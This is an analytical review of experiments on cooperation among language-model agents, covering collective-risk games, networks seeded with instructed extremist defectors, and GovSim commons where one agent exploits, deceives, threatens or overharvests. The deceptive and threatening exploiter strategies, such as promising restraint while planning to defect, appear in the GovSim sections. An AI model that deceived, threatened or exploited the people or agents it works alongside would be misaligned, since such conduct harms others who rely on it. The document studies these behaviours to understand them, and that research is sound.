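In the collective-risk game, everybody benefits if enough players contribute, and contributions beyond that point are wasted. In Willis and colleagues' version, half the group must contribute. Compared with the public goods game, many more programs cooperate after their opponents defected and defect after their opponents cooperated, so one player's defection can lead another to contribute.

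*Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses a version of this game in which contributions from all rounds count towards a single target and the models make every move. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with a probability that the experimenters vary from 0 to 100 percent. To split the target equally, each player would give 2 units per round, or 20 over the whole game. All contributions are public.

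To see how a model responds to others, the experimenters grouped it with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. In one condition the partners never gave anything. The model could give at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so the group was certain to fail and anything the model gave was wasted. A CC(1) player, the most lenient of the conditional cooperators above, would give 2 units in the first round and then stop.

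The table shows each model's average contribution over 50 games per condition, with risks of disaster from 10 to 90 percent. When a model's partners gave nothing, the group could no longer reach the target after round six in nearly all games, even if everyone contributed the maximum.

| Model | Partners give 0: until settled | Partners give 0: afterwards | Partners give 2: total | Partners give 4: total |
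|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

All five gave far more than 2 units before the outcome was settled. An equal share over six rounds is 12 units, so Claude and GPT cut back, but gradually. Gemini gave slightly more than its share and stopped once the target was out of reach. Qwen3-235B did the opposite of what a conditional cooperator would do, giving 29.9 units in total when its partners gave nothing and 18.1 when they gave their share.

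Qwen may have been making up for the others' shortfall, which is sensible if they might still cooperate. That can't explain the 12.1 units it gave after the target became unreachable. Grok tended to repeat its opening move whatever its partners did. That move was 4 in about half of its games.

GPT, Gemini and Claude also gave less when their partners gave 4 than when their partners gave 2, the opposite of what conditional cooperation predicts. GPT gave the most when the others gave exactly their share, and less when they were above or below it. This makes some sense in a game with a fixed target but doesn't fit any conditional cooperation rule.

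*Cooperation Without Adaptation* also tests how well simple rules predict each model's moves, over 28,400 decisions per model. The best rule for GPT and Grok was repeating one's own last move (94 and 86 percent correct), which resembles the persistence that Han and colleagues measured in pairs. For Claude and Gemini it was giving 2 until the outcome was settled and then stopping (86 and 99 percent), and for Qwen it was giving 2 in every round except the last (94 percent). Copying the group's last average was not the best rule for any of the five. But most of these games contained little provocation, and always predicting a contribution of 2 is correct for 81 to 96 percent of moves by every model except Grok.

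Even an agent that copies the group may keep cooperating when some of the others defect. One set of scripted partners gave the allowed amount closest to the average of the others' last contributions. If one of its five fellow players gives nothing and the rest give 2, the average is 1.6, and the script still gives 2. The script stops giving only when three of the five defect, which brings the average below 1. When everyone gives either 0 or 2, the script is therefore a CC(3) player in a group of six, and a lone exploiter among five such players does not start a cascade.

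An agent that doesn't react to defection can't pass on a cascade, but others can exploit it. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, a partner that gave nothing could expect to end with 36 units, while Qwen could expect about 9. Steady contributions from one agent also don't protect the group in a game with a target, where one missing contribution from another agent can make the group fail.

The experiment shows how a model behaves when everyone else defects from the start, whereas a cascade begins with one defector among cooperators. A model that keeps giving beside five defectors will probably tolerate one, but the threshold for Claude and GPT remains unknown. The prompt may also have encouraged giving, because the experimenters wrote that the group "must" reach the target and never stated what the player itself should aim for. In games with no risk at all, copies of Claude still contributed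 18 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 when the experimenters added that only the player's own payoff mattered. They did not try that instruction with scripted partners, so the continued giving shown in the table may partly reflect the absence of a stated goal.

### Extremists in a network

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put persistent defectors into a networked population of 104 agents. Each agent has six neighbours on average and plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of them in each of five rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers instructed five randomly placed agents to exploit trust and never forgive. When all agents ran on GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 0.830, compared with 0.954 in the same population without these extremists.

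The games are played in pairs, so an agent can punish an extremist without affecting anyone else. Each agent also knows whom it is playing and sees the last three rounds with that opponent. If defection still spreads in these games, punishment of bystanders is not the cause.

The average of 0.830 includes the extremists, who make up 4.8 percent of the population and, at six games each, make about the same share of all moves. If they always defect, as they did in all 25 moves of the sample that Chen and colleagues print, they would lower the average to 0.908 even if no other agent changed its behaviour. That would be more than a third of the drop. The average for the ordinary agents alone would then be 0.830/0.952, or about 0.87.

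Part of what remains is retaliation against the extremists themselves, which is not a cascade either. About one in twenty moves by ordinary agents is against an extremist. If ordinary agents defected in all of those games, they would have to cooperate with one another at a rate of about 0.92 to produce the observed average. The table repeats the calculation for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The table's last two rows are upper limits, because with any cooperation by or with an extremist, the remaining moves would need less cooperation to produce the same average.

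| Cooperation rate | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without extremists | 0.954 | 0.779 |
| With five extremists, all agents | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| Ordinary agents only, at most | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Between ordinary agents, at most | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Ordinary agents thus cooperated less even with each other, by at least 3.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and at least 5.5 points for GLM-4.7. These differences are small for an experiment with three runs per condition and no reported measure of variation between runs.

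The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are much stronger evidence of spread. Chen and colleagues report that its average payoff with extremists was 1.538 points per move, more than 30 percent below the level without them, which must have been at least about 2.2. Extremists take part in slightly less than a tenth of all games. Even if all those games had ended in mutual defection, at 1 point each, the games between ordinary agents could have averaged no more than about 1.6. Most of the loss must therefore have occurred in games without an extremist.

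Defection may spread through the agents' memory. After each round, every ordinary agent is told to summarize all its games in at most two sentences, focusing on whether cooperation or defection feels safer. That summary then goes into its prompt for every opponent. Some of the printed summaries apply only to the opponent that defected. For example, one agent resolved to defect against Agent 31. Another drew a general conclusion: "Cooperation feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation." An agent with this sentence in its prompt may defect against neighbours that have not defected, much as in the contagion that Kandori described. Telling agents to record each opponent's conduct separately might have reduced this spread.

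With five extremists and six neighbours per agent, only about a quarter of the ordinary agents have an extremist next to them. If those agents defected against innocent neighbours, that alone would lower average cooperation, but it would be only the first step of a cascade. In the next step, agents that never met an extremist would start defecting because their neighbours had. Chen and colleagues report cooperation only for the whole population, not by distance from the nearest extremist, so we can't tell from their figures how far defection spread.

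## What happens when one agent overharvests a shared resource?

One exploiter can overfish a shared lake until the stock collapses even if no other agent reacts, so a collapse is weak evidence that defection spread. Two experiments reported that the resource collapsed earlier when a group of language-model agents included an exploiter, but in both it is hard to tell how much of the damage the exploiter did alone.

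### The rules of GovSim

Both experiments use GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues that the earlier lake examples came from. Its three settings share the same arithmetic. Agents catch fish from a lake, graze flocks of sheep on a common pasture, or run factories on a river, where each pallet of goods pollutes one percent of the water. The stock starts at 100 units. Each month, the agents harvest in private, see one another's harvests and talk, and then the remaining stock doubles. If they ask for more units than are available, the simulation hands them out at random until none remain. A stock that falls below 5 units never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months.

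Survival time is the number of months before the stock collapses, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. Gain is an agent's total harvest, at most 120 if the group shares equally and never overharvests. Equality is 100 when all agents harvest the same amount and falls as their totals diverge. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed an equal share of the sustainability threshold.

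Many groups fail these tests even with no exploiter present. GPT-4o did best of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024, but its groups lasted the full year in only 53.3 percent of runs. Several smaller models emptied every resource in the first month.

### What the other fishers can do about it

Write S for the stock at the start of a month and H for the total harvest. Next month's stock is 2(S − H), up to the limit of 100. The stock stays level when S equals 2H, and otherwise its distance from 2H doubles every month, because

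2(S − H) − 2H = 2(S − 2H).

In the earlier example, four fishers take 10 tons each and an exploiter takes 20, so H is 60 tons and the stock would have to be 120 tons to stay level. The stock is 20 tons short of that in the first month, 40 in the second and 80 in the third.

The other four can first respond in month two, once the exploiter's first catch is public. The table shows the results of different responses if the exploiter keeps taking 20. It omits GovSim's rounding to whole tons and assumes that the fishers split the last fish about equally.

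| Response from month two | Stock in months 1 to 4 | Lake empty in | Exploiter's catch over the year | Catch of each other fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep taking 10 | 100, 80, 40, 0 | month 3 | 48 | 28 |
| One takes 20, three take 10 | 100, 80, 20, 0 | month 3 | 44 | 34 for the one, 24 for the three |
| All four take 20 | 100, 80, 0, 0 | month 2 | 36 | 26 |
| All four cut to 7.5 | 100, 80, 60, 20 | month 4 | 64 | 29 |
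| All four cut to 5 | 100, 80, 80, 80 | never | 240 | 65 |
| All four cut to 4 for two months, then take 7.5 | 100, 80, 88, 100 | never | 240 | 85.5 |

The other four agents have to drop to 5 tons each to hold the stock at 80 tons, or go lower for a while to let the lake refill, after which they can sustainably catch 7.5 tons each. Cutting straight to 7.5 tons delays the collapse by only one month, because with the exploiter's 20 tons the total catch is 50, which only a full lake can replace. If the four wait until month three, when 40 tons are left, the exploiter's catch alone equals the sustainability threshold, and they would have to stop fishing altogether.

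The lake is empty in month three whether nobody reacts or one fisher retaliates, so survival time alone can't distinguish the two cases. The lone retaliator catches 34 tons, compared with 28 if it hadn't reacted, while the three who stay at 10 lose 4 tons each. As in the public goods game, the retaliator's catches look the same as those of a second exploiter.

A group can also respond to the size of the stock rather than to the exploiter. Suppose each of the four other agents always takes a tenth of the fish in the lake and the exploiter takes a fifth. Together they remove 60 percent each month and the rest doubles, so the stock shrinks by a fifth. At the start of month twelve the lake still holds 8.6 tons, so the run would count as survival in GovSim, although more than nine tenths of the fish are gone. Over the year the exploiter catches 93 tons and the others 47 each, compared with 120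 for each agent on a well-managed lake.

All these responses can happen only if the exploiter leaves something in the lake after the first month. If it takes 60 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake is empty before a cascade can start.

### A greedy newcomer among GPT-4o agents

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth. They told the new agent that it did not care whether any fish remained in the future, just wanted to make money, and was willing to break the rules. They ran this experiment five times in each of the three settings and compared the results with ordinary GPT-4o runs.

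| | Ordinary groups | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

With 15 runs per condition, the survival rates correspond to 8 runs without the newcomer and 5 with it. This difference is weak evidence that the newcomer affects survival. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap of three or more runs, in either direction, in 46 percent of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). All five fishery groups survived with and without the newcomer, so the gap comes entirely from the other two settings. The number of surviving groups fell from one to none in the pasture and from two to none in the pollution setting.

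There were two other changes besides the newcomer. The four original agents received a new instruction saying that they were locals who care about their village. They also started as a group of four, which can sustainably take 12.5 units each, while a group of five can take only 10 each. Isolating the effect of greed would require a run in which an ordinary fifth agent joins after three months.

The appendix reports a mean and a standard deviation for each setting, and with only five runs per setting, these are enough to work out when each run ended. In the pasture, three runs ended in month four and two in month five. In the pollution setting, one ended in month two, one in month three and three in month four. The newcomer first harvested in month four. Of the ten runs that failed, two ended before that harvest and six ended in the same month, when the other agents chose their own harvests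 without seeing the newcomer's. At most two of the ten collapses, the ones in month five, could therefore involve a reaction to what the newcomer took.

The harvests in the pollution setting suggest that the original four agents showed restraint. In the three runs that reached month four, the group used all 100 units that month, and the equality figures are consistent with the newcomer taking 76 to 80 units and the others taking 5 or 6 each. Since nothing was left over in any of these runs, the newcomer probably asked for everything available. If so, it would have destroyed the river regardless of what the other factory owners did.

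The pasture had a different problem, because much of its grass was apparently gone before the newcomer arrived. Reported gains there average 11.5 per agent, or about 58 units for the whole group. Running down a full pasture takes at least 98 units of consumption, so the figures apparently cover only the months from the newcomer's arrival onwards. If so, the pasture held no more than about 60 units on average at that point, and four shepherds with no exploiter among them had already lost at least 40 percent of the grass in three months. Counting this way would also exaggerate the overall fall in gain, from 66.0 to 34.8, because it compares at most nine months of harvests with twelve.

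In the fishery, by the same reading, the groups with a newcomer caught more fish per month than ordinary GPT-4o groups, about 45 tons against 30. (The appendix compares them with a gain of 108.8 per agent, but that is the figure for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's was 71.4.) Ordinary GPT-4o groups are so cautious that they leave about 20 tons a month in the lake that they could have taken without shrinking the stock, and an exploiter can take this surplus. The equality figure suggests that the newcomer took around 15 tons a month and the others 7 or 8 each, which is close to what a full lake can support indefinitely.

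Discussion also seems to have helped. In one run that Piatti and colleagues show month by month, the newcomer harvested heavily at first and then took much less. A conversation from the fishery illustrates how this can happen. The newcomer, Luke, has caught 40 of the group's 80 tons, and only 20 remain to breed. If the group repeated these catches, the lake would be empty the next month. Nobody threatens to match Luke's catch, but another fisher, John, says he is concerned, cites the amount Luke caught and asks him to consider adjusting. Luke admits that he has been "more aggressive" and proposes a meeting to work out a sustainable plan.

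According to the caption, this conversation is from GPT-4, not GPT-4o, so it may not come from the 15 runs in the comparison. It does show a response that agents could not make in the pairwise games of the earlier sections, where they could answer a defection only with a move of their own.

### Six ways to be uncooperative

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim with newer models and a more elaborate exploiter. One agent in a group of four follows a plan that sets out what to take and what to say each month, and the plan can change as the run unfolds. The plans belong to six types:

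- Greedy exploitation takes more than a fair share from the start.
- Strategic deception promises restraint while planning to defect.
- Threat demands a large harvest and warns that any opposition will cost the group everything.
- Punishment cooperates until somebody takes too much, then overharvests in return.
- First-mover advantage takes a lot early, so that the others have to adjust.
- Panic buying overharvests for fear that others will do so first.

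The table averages the results over all six.

| Model | Survival rate, all cooperative | Survival rate, one uncooperative | Survival time, all cooperative | Survival time, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10 months | 3.5 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8 months | 2.0 months |
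| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 months | 4.6 months |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1 month | 1.0 month |

The effect of an exploiter is clearest with the two OpenAI models, because their groups never failed without one. Mistral 7B's groups emptied the resource in the first month even without an exploiter, so adding one could not make the outcome worse.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared the six types in the fishery, using GPT-4.1-mini. The fishery collapsed fastest under greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage, followed by threat and panic buying. It lasted longer under deception. Punishment was the least destructive, though according to one sentence in the paper, the fishery survived longest under deception. Their explanation is that punishment starts only after another agent has broken the limit.

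In a printed example of the rule, the agent takes 6 to 8 tons a month and announces that it will take 40 every month, permanently, once anyone exceeds 8. This is a grim trigger strategy. As long as nobody exceeds 8, the agent takes less than the 10 tons that members of the ordinary groups took, so it is closer to an extremely strict conditional cooperator and isn't an exploiter in the sense used here. The agent did well, but its retaliation can still do harm. Once it starts taking 40 tons from a full lake, the stock falls from 100 to 72 to 16 and runs out in the third month, even if the other three agents never take more than 8.

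If that example is taken literally, even an ordinary catch of 10 tons would trigger the punishment. Groups that lasted must therefore have contained agents that heeded the warning and cut back, or punishers that allowed larger catches. Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not report which was the case, or how much individual agents harvested in any run.

Without data on those harvests, arithmetic gives only a rough idea of who emptied the lake. In the ordinary groups of both OpenAI models, four agents took 10 tons each a month, and their total of 40 tons was 10 less than a full lake replaces. Suppose one agent switches to 25 tons a month, as in the printed example of a greedy plan, while the other three keep taking 10. The stock then falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in month four.

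The GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted 5.2 months on average. The GPT-5-mini groups averaged 6.0 months, but that includes the 20% of runs that survived the whole year. The remaining runs lasted about 4.5 months. An exploiter's own catch is therefore enough to explain collapses this early. However, the averages combine exploiters that take very different amounts, so they don't rule out that the other agents made things worse in some runs.

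The greedy and first-mover plans are harder to explain. Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe survival times under both as "near zero", although GovSim's measure cannot go below one month. To empty the lake by the second month while three neighbours take 10 tons each, an exploiter has to take at least 37 tons a month. Either these exploiters took much more than 25 tons, or the agents around them increased their own catches. If a cascade occurred anywhere in this experiment, it was probably under these two plans, and a list of monthly catches would show whether it did.

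Over-usage, the percentage of harvests above the sustainable share, can't show whether the other agents changed their behaviour in response to an exploiter. It rose from zero to 34.4 percent in the GPT-4.1-mini groups. A single exploiter makes only a quarter of the harvests in a group of four, so other agents seem to have exceeded the sustainable share too. They can do so without taking more fish, because the share shrinks with the stock. When the lake is down to 70 tons, the share is 8.75 tons per agent, so a fisher who still takes the 10 tons that were sustainable in month one counts as overharvesting. In the example with a 25-ton exploiter, 10 of the 16 harvests exceed the sustainable share, although none of the other three agents has changed its behaviour.

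Against an exploiter that steadily took 25 tons a month, the other three agents could have held the stock at 90 from month two by cutting their catches from 10 tons each to 6.7. Most groups either did not cut back enough or faced an exploiter that responded by taking more, as the threatening agents had said they would.

### Overuse without an exploiter

A shared resource can also run down when no agent stands out as the exploiter. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a shared energy reserve. Each group ran on copies of a single model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night but had a daytime surplus of only 7.25, so it was 2.75 short and the group was 11 short. Agents could store energy, add to the reserve, draw on it or switch off part of their demand. They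 were instructed to keep their own supply going and told that heavy use could reduce the group's future capacity.

The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours. Unlike the fish, it regrows slowly when nearly empty and when nearly full, and fastest in between. If K is its capacity, S its current level and r its growth rate, it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K)

in each round, and this is largest at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only r. In the mildest condition the reserve could replace up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, and in the harshest only 9.17.

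All three models kept the reserve at least half full on average as long as it could replace the 11 kilowatt-hours that the group lacked. When it could not replace that much, they all overdrew it. In the harshest condition, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds and averaged 39 to 58 percent below that level over all 24 rounds. Each figure comes from ten runs per model, and the difference between scarcity and abundance was statistically clear for every model.

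These agents cannot have been retaliating against one another, because they could not tell who had withdrawn what. They saw only the current state of the reserve and their own batteries, exchanged no messages and had no record of earlier rounds. They may still have reacted to the reserve's falling level, as some of the programs in Willis and colleagues' resource game do.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a single planner could have kept the reserve productive in every condition. In the harshest condition, the initial gap was less than 2 kilowatt-hours a round, or under half a kilowatt-hour per agent out of a nightly demand of 10. Even agents that cared only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would have overdrawn it by about as much as the models did. Short-sightedness could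 therefore explain the pattern without defection spreading from one agent to the next.

In the experiments with an exploiter, a collapse can be attributed to the exploiter, or to the other agents' reaction to it, only to the extent that it is worse than what would have happened with the same agents and no exploiter. GPT-4o groups in GovSim failed in 7 of 15 runs without any newcomer, and the shepherds who lost 40 percent of their grass were already on course to lose it before their newcomer arrived.

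### A missed payment in the last round

Some failures leave the other agents no time to react. In the collective-risk game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, contributions add up to exactly the group's target of 120 units if all six players give 2 in every round. The experimenters also tested every pair of models in mixed groups, with one to five players from one model and the rest from the other. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

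Qwen tends to give 2 in every round except the last, so the pool ends at 118 if the other five agents each give exactly 2 throughout. Across all the mixed tables, when the group entered the last round needing one more equal share from each agent to reach the target, Qwen gave nothing in 92 percent of cases and Gemini gave nothing in 0.1 percent. The game ends after that round, so the other agents cannot retaliate or make up the difference.

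Exploitation is also a poor explanation for Qwen's omission. In games among its own copies, Qwen skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others' shares were enough, so it seems to be responding to the round number. An agent that cooperates in nine rounds out of ten but ignores whether its last contribution matters can still do as much harm here as a deliberate free rider.

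The outcome depends on how much room for error the other players leave. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 usually give somewhat more than their share, and groups made up mostly of either model covered the missing payment. A single Grok player helped five copies of Qwen reach the target in most games. Similar slack let GPT-4o's cautious fishers support a newcomer. It protects the group from a small shortfall, but the generous members contribute extra in every game, even when everyone else cooperates.

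Because single contributions decide whether these games fail, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* could calculate how much of the failure Qwen accounts for. Of the 323 mixed games with Qwen that missed the target, 92 percent would have succeeded if Qwen had given 2 wherever it gave nothing in the last round and every other recorded move had stayed the same. The calculation isolates the effect of Qwen's moves, but it does not show whether Qwen could be persuaded to contribute.

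### Replaying the harvests

The same method would work for an exploited lake. Neither GovSim experiment separates the effect of the exploiter's own harvests from the effect of the other agents' reactions, because both compare a group with an exploiter to a group without one, and those groups differ in both respects. To separate the effects, an experimenter could combine the exploiter's monthly harvests from a recorded run with the other agents' harvests from ordinary runs without an exploiter, then use GovSim's rules to calculate how the stock would have developed in this third case.

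The difference between the ordinary run and the replay is the damage the exploiter does directly, and the difference between the replay and the recorded run is the effect of the others' reaction. If the recorded lake was empty in month two but the replay, with the four neighbours held at 10 tons, lasts until month three, the neighbours' reaction emptied the lake a month sooner. If the recorded lake survived the year but the replay empties in month three, the neighbours' restraint saved it, or the exploiter's later moderation alone was not enough. The replay requires no new model calls, and Piatti and colleagues have published the full results of their simulations. For runs like those in the pollution setting, where the newcomer took almost everything in its first month, the replay would probably show no reaction.

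The experimenter has to decide how to hold the other agents' catches fixed. If they are fixed in tons, a 20-ton exploiter empties the lake in month three, but if all agents, including the exploiter, take fixed shares of the stock, the lake outlasts the year. An agent that takes less from a shrinking lake may be showing restraint towards the exploiter or following the rule it always follows. To tell which, the experimenter could run a live group with no exploiter and each month remove the tonnage the exploiter would have taken, presenting it as a natural loss such as disease. If agents harvest more when a neighbour took the fish than when disease killed them, they are reacting to the defection and not only to the scarcity.

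The exploiter can also react to the other agents. Luke offered to change his plans after one conversation, and the threatening agents in the second experiment take more when somebody opposes them. An exploiter's recorded harvests therefore partly reflect the other agents' influence. Scripting the exploiter to take a set amount every month would remove this complication, but it would also make persuasion useless.

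A clear reaction to the exploiter would not be enough to show a defection cascade, because the four fishers might each be retaliating independently. To test whether one fisher's retaliation triggers the next, the experimenter would have to hold the first retaliator's catch at 10 tons and let the other three play on. If those three now keep cooperating despite the exploiter, the first retaliation had triggered theirs in the earlier run.

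## Does a longer memory of past defections erode cooperation?

An agent can hold a defection against its partner only while the defection appears in its prompt. A longer record gives the agent more to retaliate for, but also more evidence about whether the partner defects habitually or slipped once. Liu and colleagues varied the length of this record and found that most groups cooperated less when they could see more of the past, which they call the "memory curse". Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a long record makes it hard for agents to return to cooperation if it contains many defections, since a long record of cooperation does no harm.

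### Seven models and four games

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. They told the agents to maximize their long-run payoff and to write a short argument before each move.

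One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, and another was a public goods game with three players. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both players get the lower one, and then the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 4 against a partner who claims 5 therefore earns 6, so each player has a reason to undercut the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the fourth, the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a player who exploits a cooperator can get 20. (The published rules give only one of the two players this temptation. The other would get 6.)

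Selfish players could sustain cooperation in all four games. Under the grim trigger formula given earlier, the threat of permanent retaliation deters defection if the chance of another round is at least one quarter in the traveler's dilemma, one half in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and five eighths in the trust game. The agents believed this chance was 99 percent. Players need to see only the previous round for the threat to work, because if they defect after any round that contained a defection, they never return to cooperation. So standard theory gives no reason why agents that see 80 rounds should do worse than agents that see two.

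The table shows how often the agents cooperated, in percent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | Length 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
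| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With two rounds visible, copies of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, earned 189 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the 200 for mutual cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, they earned 114, little more than the 100 for mutual defection. Their scores also fell as the game went on, so the average with 80 rounds visible rose from 114 to 134 when Liu and colleagues gave more weight to early rounds.

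Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations as declining and 10 as stable, meaning that cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more except at the shortest lengths. The classification is a little rough. In the trust game, Qwen counts as stable although its cooperation dipped to 90.2 percent at length 10, and Mistral-7B counts as declining because its cooperation fell from 37.8 to 34.8 percent. But in 15 of the 18 declining combinations, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between lengths 2 and 80, and the other three involve Mistral-7B. A model can also be stable in one game and collapse in another. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at every length from 1 to 80.

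A long record could keep agents defecting. Suppose an agent cooperates if at least half of its partner's visible moves were cooperative. After a long spell of mutual defection, an agent that sees two rounds resumes cooperating as soon as its partner cooperates once. An agent that sees 80 rounds resumes only after its partner has cooperated 40 times in a row and been exploited each time. A long record also protects cooperation after a good start, because an agent that sees 80 rounds keeps cooperating through 40 defections, while an agent that sees two rounds stops after two defections in a row.

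Under such a rule, a longer record makes the result depend more on how the game began, so repeated runs should differ more. In the public goods game, the standard deviation across Llama-4-Scout's three runs did rise, from 0.2 percentage points at length 2 to 24.0 at length 80. GPT-OSS-20B did not show this pattern and ended near 5 percent in every run of the same game.

### Playing without a record

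Agents with no record also did badly. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. Such players, like the random partners described earlier, give their partners no reason to cooperate.

With no past rounds visible (length 0), six of the seven models contributed to the public good in less than 12 percent of moves, and all seven cooperated in less than 15 percent of moves in the trust game. Cooperation was this low even though the prompt still included the standard sentence that the other player would see their move in future rounds, which was false at this length. A single visible round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99 percent for every model.

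The best memory length differs between games and models. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good at length 1 but did 74 percent of the time at length 2. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 0.4 percent of moves in the traveler's dilemma at length 1, but this figure is misleading because its copies earned 4 points a round. They were apparently both claiming 4 almost every time, one step below what counts as cooperation.

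### Invented cooperation

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, which might itself make models play worse. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares results for records containing 78 invented rounds and two real ones with results for ordinary records.

| Cooperation in the trust game | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented, 2 real |
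|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

Prompt length can't explain the difference between the last two columns, so the content of the record matters. But all five models cooperated more with the invented record than with a genuine record of two rounds. The invented record therefore hid old defections and also gave the agents false evidence that their partner was reliable. Measuring the effect of forgetting alone would require filling the gap with text of the same length that carries no information about the partner.

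The benefit shrinks quickly as the share of real rounds grows. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, no model cooperated in more than a third of its moves, although an agent that followed the half-or-more rule above would have cooperated every time. The models must therefore be giving extra weight either to defections or to the most recent rounds, which were always the real ones.

In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tested invented rounds that mixed highest and lowest claims in roughly the proportions of the model's own play. GPT-OSS-20B then cooperated in 3.1 percent of moves, compared with 41.8 percent when the invented rounds were all cooperative. Mistral-7B cooperated in 28.8 percent of moves with the mixed rounds and 52.4 percent with the all-cooperative ones.

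### Long memories next to short ones

In another test, an agent that could see two past rounds played the trust game with a copy of itself that could see 80. The long-memory agent cooperated less in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, with cooperation rates of 32.3 percent for the short-memory agent and 4.2 percent for the long-memory agent, and smallest for Mistral-7B, with 40.7 and 30.5 percent. However, the short-memory agent always had the first seat. If the two seats had different payoffs, as the published rules suggest, part of the gap could come from the seat, and repeating the test with the seats swapped would show whether it does.

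Liu and colleagues also put agents with different memory lengths together in the three-player public goods game. This tests whether one long-memory agent makes the other two defect as well, which would be a step towards a cascade.

| Group's cooperation rate | No long memory | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |
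| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the result "social contagion." Their example is GPT-OSS-20B, whose average cooperation fell by 19 percentage points when one agent in the group had a long memory. That average includes the long-memory agent itself. In groups with two long-memory agents, each cooperated in about 5 percent of moves. If a single long-memory agent did the same, its two partners must have cooperated in about 40 percent of moves, about 8 points less than in a group without one. The long-memory agent's own defections would then account for about three quarters of the fall.

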